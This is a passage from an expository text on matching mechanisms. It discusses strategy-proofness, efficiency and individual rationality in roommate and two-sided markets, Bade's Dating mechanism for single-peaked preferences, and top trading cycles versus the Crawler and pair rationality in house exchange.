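satisfy top dominance. If we replace the third with 3, 2, 4, 1, they don't, because the second list has 2, 1 and 4 in that order and the new one has 2, 4 and 1.

Groups are harder to deter from misreporting than individuals. In section 5's counterexample to Eeckhout's condition, if everyone reports truthfully, student 3 keeps students 1 and 2 from their first choices but ends up with tutor C. If the students propose and student 3 ranks C first instead, students 1 and 2 get their first choices and student 3 still gets C. A student can therefore misreport to help others without getting a worse tutor, and could perhaps be paid to do so.

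A mechanism is *non-bossy* if nobody can change another agent's partner by reporting different preferences without also changing their own partner. Mandal proves that with at least five agents on each side, no stable mechanism is non-bossy under his two assumptions about the lists, whether or not the preferences are single-peaked. Whenever a stable and strategy-proof mechanism exists on his single-peaked domains, the Gale-Shapley procedure with one side or the other proposing also gives a weaker guarantee, that no group can lie in a way that makes all its members strictly better off. The negative result doesn't apply to narcissistic preferences because each agent's list has to start with its own name, so the agents don't share a set of admissible lists.

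### Giving up stability

If stability and truthfulness conflict, we can ask for properties weaker than stability. A matching is *efficient* if no other matching would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. It is *individually rational* if nobody would rather be alone than with their partner. With strict preferences, every stable matching has both properties, but a matching with both may still have blocking pairs.

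Efficiency and truthfulness are easy to combine. Roth lets the students choose in a fixed order, each taking a favourite among the tutors who are left. No student can gain by lying, and neither can any tutor, because the mechanism ignores the tutors' reports. For roommates, there is little alternative to a mechanism of this kind. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that if an even number of agents must all share and may have any strict preferences, every efficient mechanism in which no group can gain by lying is a *sequential dictatorship*. In such a mechanism, one agent picks any partner, then another agent picks from those who remain, and so on. Who picks next may depend on earlier choices.

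When agents may stay single, a dictatorship isn't individually rational, because the dictator might pick somebody who would rather be alone. Alcalde and Barberà proved that in two-sided markets with at least two agents on each side and unrestricted preferences, no mechanism is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational. Bade proves this with the four-agent profile, with 1 and 2 on one side and 3 and 4 on the other. In this profile, only the two stable matchings are efficient and individually rational. Suppose the mechanism matches 1 with 4 and 2 with 3.

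1. Let agent 4 report that it accepts only agent 2. If the mechanism then gave it 2, the lie would have paid, so 4 must end up alone. Agent 2 must be with 3, because otherwise 2 would be alone as well, and pairing 2 with 4 would improve on that.
2. Now let agent 3 also report that it accepts only its favourite, agent 1. Agent 3 had 2 before this change, and getting 1 would be a gain, so 3 must end up alone.
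3. If 3 changes its report first and 4 second, the same reasoning leaves 4 alone. The final reports are the same in both cases, so 3 and 4 are both alone, and therefore so are 1 and 2.
4. But pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would give all four an acceptable partner, so the mechanism isn't efficient.

If the mechanism picks the other matching, the same argument works with agents 1 and 2 shortening their lists.

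For roommates with unrestricted preferences, no mechanism can have all three properties, even with only three agents. Bade shows that if someone ranks agent i first, a mechanism with all three properties must give i a partner at least as good as that person. Otherwise i could get that person by reporting that i accepts nobody else. In the circle of three agents from section 4, who all dislike being alone, each is somebody's first choice. All three must therefore get a partner, but only two of them can be paired.

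Neither proof works if reports have to be single-peaked. In the first, agent 3 has to report that it accepts 1 but not 2, although 2 lies between 1 and 3 on the axis. The second uses the circle of three, which isn't single-peaked (section 4).

### Dating

Bade shows that a mechanism called *Dating* has all three properties when roommates have single-peaked preferences and may stay single. Everyone starts alone and gradually gets better dates, which become permanent only when they can't be improved. An agent is *stuck* if there is no other remaining agent such that both prefer each other to their current dates.

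1. If any agents are stuck, match them permanently with their current dates and remove them. An agent who is stuck alone stays single. Repeat until nobody is stuck.
2. Look for two agents without dates, l on the left and r on the right, such that l would like to move right, r would like to move left, and any remaining agents between them are all dating each other. If nobody is between them, l and r start dating.
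3. If there are couples between them, l joins the couples' left-hand members and r joins the right-hand members. The leftmost agent on the left-hand side now dates the leftmost on the right-hand side, the next dates the next, and so on. Go back to step 1.

In one of Bade's examples, agents 1, 2 and 3 rank everybody in the order 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and agents 4, 5 and 6 rank everybody in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Initially, no agent is stuck.

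| Round | Couples | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2 and 4, 3 and 5 | 1, 6 |
| 3 | 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6 | nobody |

In round 2, agents 2 and 5 join the couple between them, and 3 and 4 each move to a partner further away, whom they prefer. The same happens in round 3. Agents 3 and 4 now have their first choices, so the mechanism makes their matches permanent. This leaves 2 with 5.

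Each move in step 3 is an improvement because preferences are single-peaked. If an agent prefers someone further right to its current date, the next partner to the right is either that person or someone in between, and the agent prefers either one to its current date.

Lying doesn't help an agent. Suppose agent i's favourite is on its right. If i claims a favourite on its left, or ranks itself first, it ends up alone or with someone on its left, whom it likes no better than being alone. Any other report affects only how far i moves to the right.

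- If the report makes i stop too early, i keeps its current date. A truthful i would have got a date at least as good, because dates never get worse.
- If it makes i continue when a truthful i would be stuck, i can only end up with someone who prefers i to their own current date. Agent i likes all such people less than the date it has, and nobody else will become willing later, since their dates only improve too.

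In the four-agent profile, agents 2 and 3 start dating first. Agent 2 then has its first choice, so the match is permanent, and 1 is left with 4. Agent 4 would have gained by reporting 2, 3, 4, 1 to a stable mechanism that picked this matching. Under Dating, 2 and 3 still pair up, and because the false report ranks being alone above being with 1, agent 4 ends up alone.

Dating makes truthful reporting safe, but the matching it produces may not be stable. In the six-agent example, agents 1 and 6 are each other's first choice, but Dating matches 1 with 4 and 6 with 3, so both would gain by leaving together. The only stable matching pairs 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4, because everyone on each side ranks the other side in the same order. Dating is therefore suitable only where an organiser can hold people to the result, as a college might with its dormitory rooms.

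Bade adapts Dating to two-sided markets in which everyone has a position on one axis. The agents are split into two pools. One contains the men who look right and the women who look left, and the other contains the men who look left and the women who look right. Dating then runs separately in each pool.

When nobody may stay single, Dating has no starting point. For four agents on an axis, Bade gives a different mechanism, which pairs the two outer agents with each other and the two inner ones with each other, unless all four prefer another matching, which it then picks. The two alternatives can't both be better for everybody, because agent 2 would then prefer both 1 and 4 to 3, who lies between them, and single-peaked preferences rule that out. This makes the mechanism strategy-proof as well as efficient. In the flat example from section 4, which has no stable matching, it pairs the untidy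 agent 4 with agent 2, and agent 1 with agent 3. With unrestricted preferences over the three possible matchings, only a dictatorship would be both efficient and strategy-proof.

### When agents own objects

Similar questions arise when agents exchange objects, such as houses, instead of choosing each other. Each agent owns one house and strictly ranks all the houses, and only the agents have preferences. Individual rationality now means that no agent ends up with a house they like less than the one they started with.

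The standard mechanism is *top trading cycles*, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced in 1974. Every agent points to the owner of their favourite house, possibly themselves. This always creates at least one circle, and everyone in a circle gets the house of the agent they point to and leaves. The remaining agents repeat the process with the remaining houses until no one is left. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that with unrestricted preferences this is the only mechanism that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational.

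That is no longer true if preferences are single-peaked, for example when houses differ only in size and everyone has an ideal size. In 2019 Bade introduced another mechanism with all three properties, the *Crawler*.

1. Go through the agents from the smallest house to the largest, and stop at the first whose favourite remaining house is not larger than the one they are in.
2. This agent takes their favourite, which is either their current house or a smaller one, and leaves.
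3. If it was a smaller one, the agent who was in it moves to the next larger house, whose occupant moves to the next, and so on until the house that has just become free is occupied. All of them wanted a larger house, so by single-peakedness each is better off.
4. Repeat with the remaining agents and houses.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a small, a medium and a large house. Agents 1 and 2 both want the largest house they can get, and agent 3 wants the smallest. Under top trading cycles, agents 1 and 3 point at each other and swap, and agent 2 keeps the medium house. Under the Crawler, agent 3 is the first who doesn't want a larger house and takes the small one. Agent 1 then moves up to the medium house and agent 2 to the large one. Both outcomes are efficient, but top trading cycles gives agent 1 their first choice and agent 2 their second, while the Crawler gives agent 1 their second choice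 and agent 2 their first. Like Dating, the Crawler spreads small improvements over several agents, while top trading cycles lets two agents move directly to their first choices. Hadi Hosseini and Yuki Tamura showed in 2022 that if the houses are first handed out at random, every allocation has the same probability under both mechanisms.

Agents 1 and 3 could complain about the Crawler's result, because swapping their original houses would give 1 a better house than the Crawler does and 3 the same one. A mechanism is *pair rational* if no two agents could swap their original houses and leave one better off than under the mechanism and the other no worse off. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Pair rationality and top trading cycles on single-peaked and single-dipped domains*, start from their earlier result that, with unrestricted preferences, top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is strategy-proof,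 individually rational and pair rational. This resembles Alcalde and Barberà's characterisation of the Gale-Shapley procedure, because in a two-sided market individual rationality and pair rationality together amount to stability.

Ekici and Yenmez show that their characterisation, too, fails on single-peaked preferences with three or more agents. The Crawler isn't pair rational, so they construct another mechanism as the counterexample. For three agents, it differs from top trading cycles only when their first choices form a single three-way cycle. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own the small, medium and large houses. Agent 1 ranks the houses medium, small, large, agent 2 ranks them large, medium, small, and agent 3 ranks them small, medium, large. Top trading cycles gives everyone their first choice. The new mechanism has 2 and 3 swap and leaves 1 in the small house, so 2 gets a first choice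 while 1 and 3 get their second. This is worse for two agents and better for none, but no two owners could do better by swapping their original houses. The three properties therefore don't single out top trading cycles, though the counterexample gives no reason to use the new mechanism.

Uniqueness returns under the opposite assumption, that preferences are *single-dipped*. Each agent then has a least favourite size and likes houses more the further they are from it. Everyone's favourite is the smallest or the largest remaining house, so either at least one of the owners of these two houses keeps their own or the two owners swap. Individual rationality and pair rationality force this in every round, and Ekici and Yenmez conclude that top trading cycles is the only mechanism with these two properties, even among mechanisms that are not strategy-proof.
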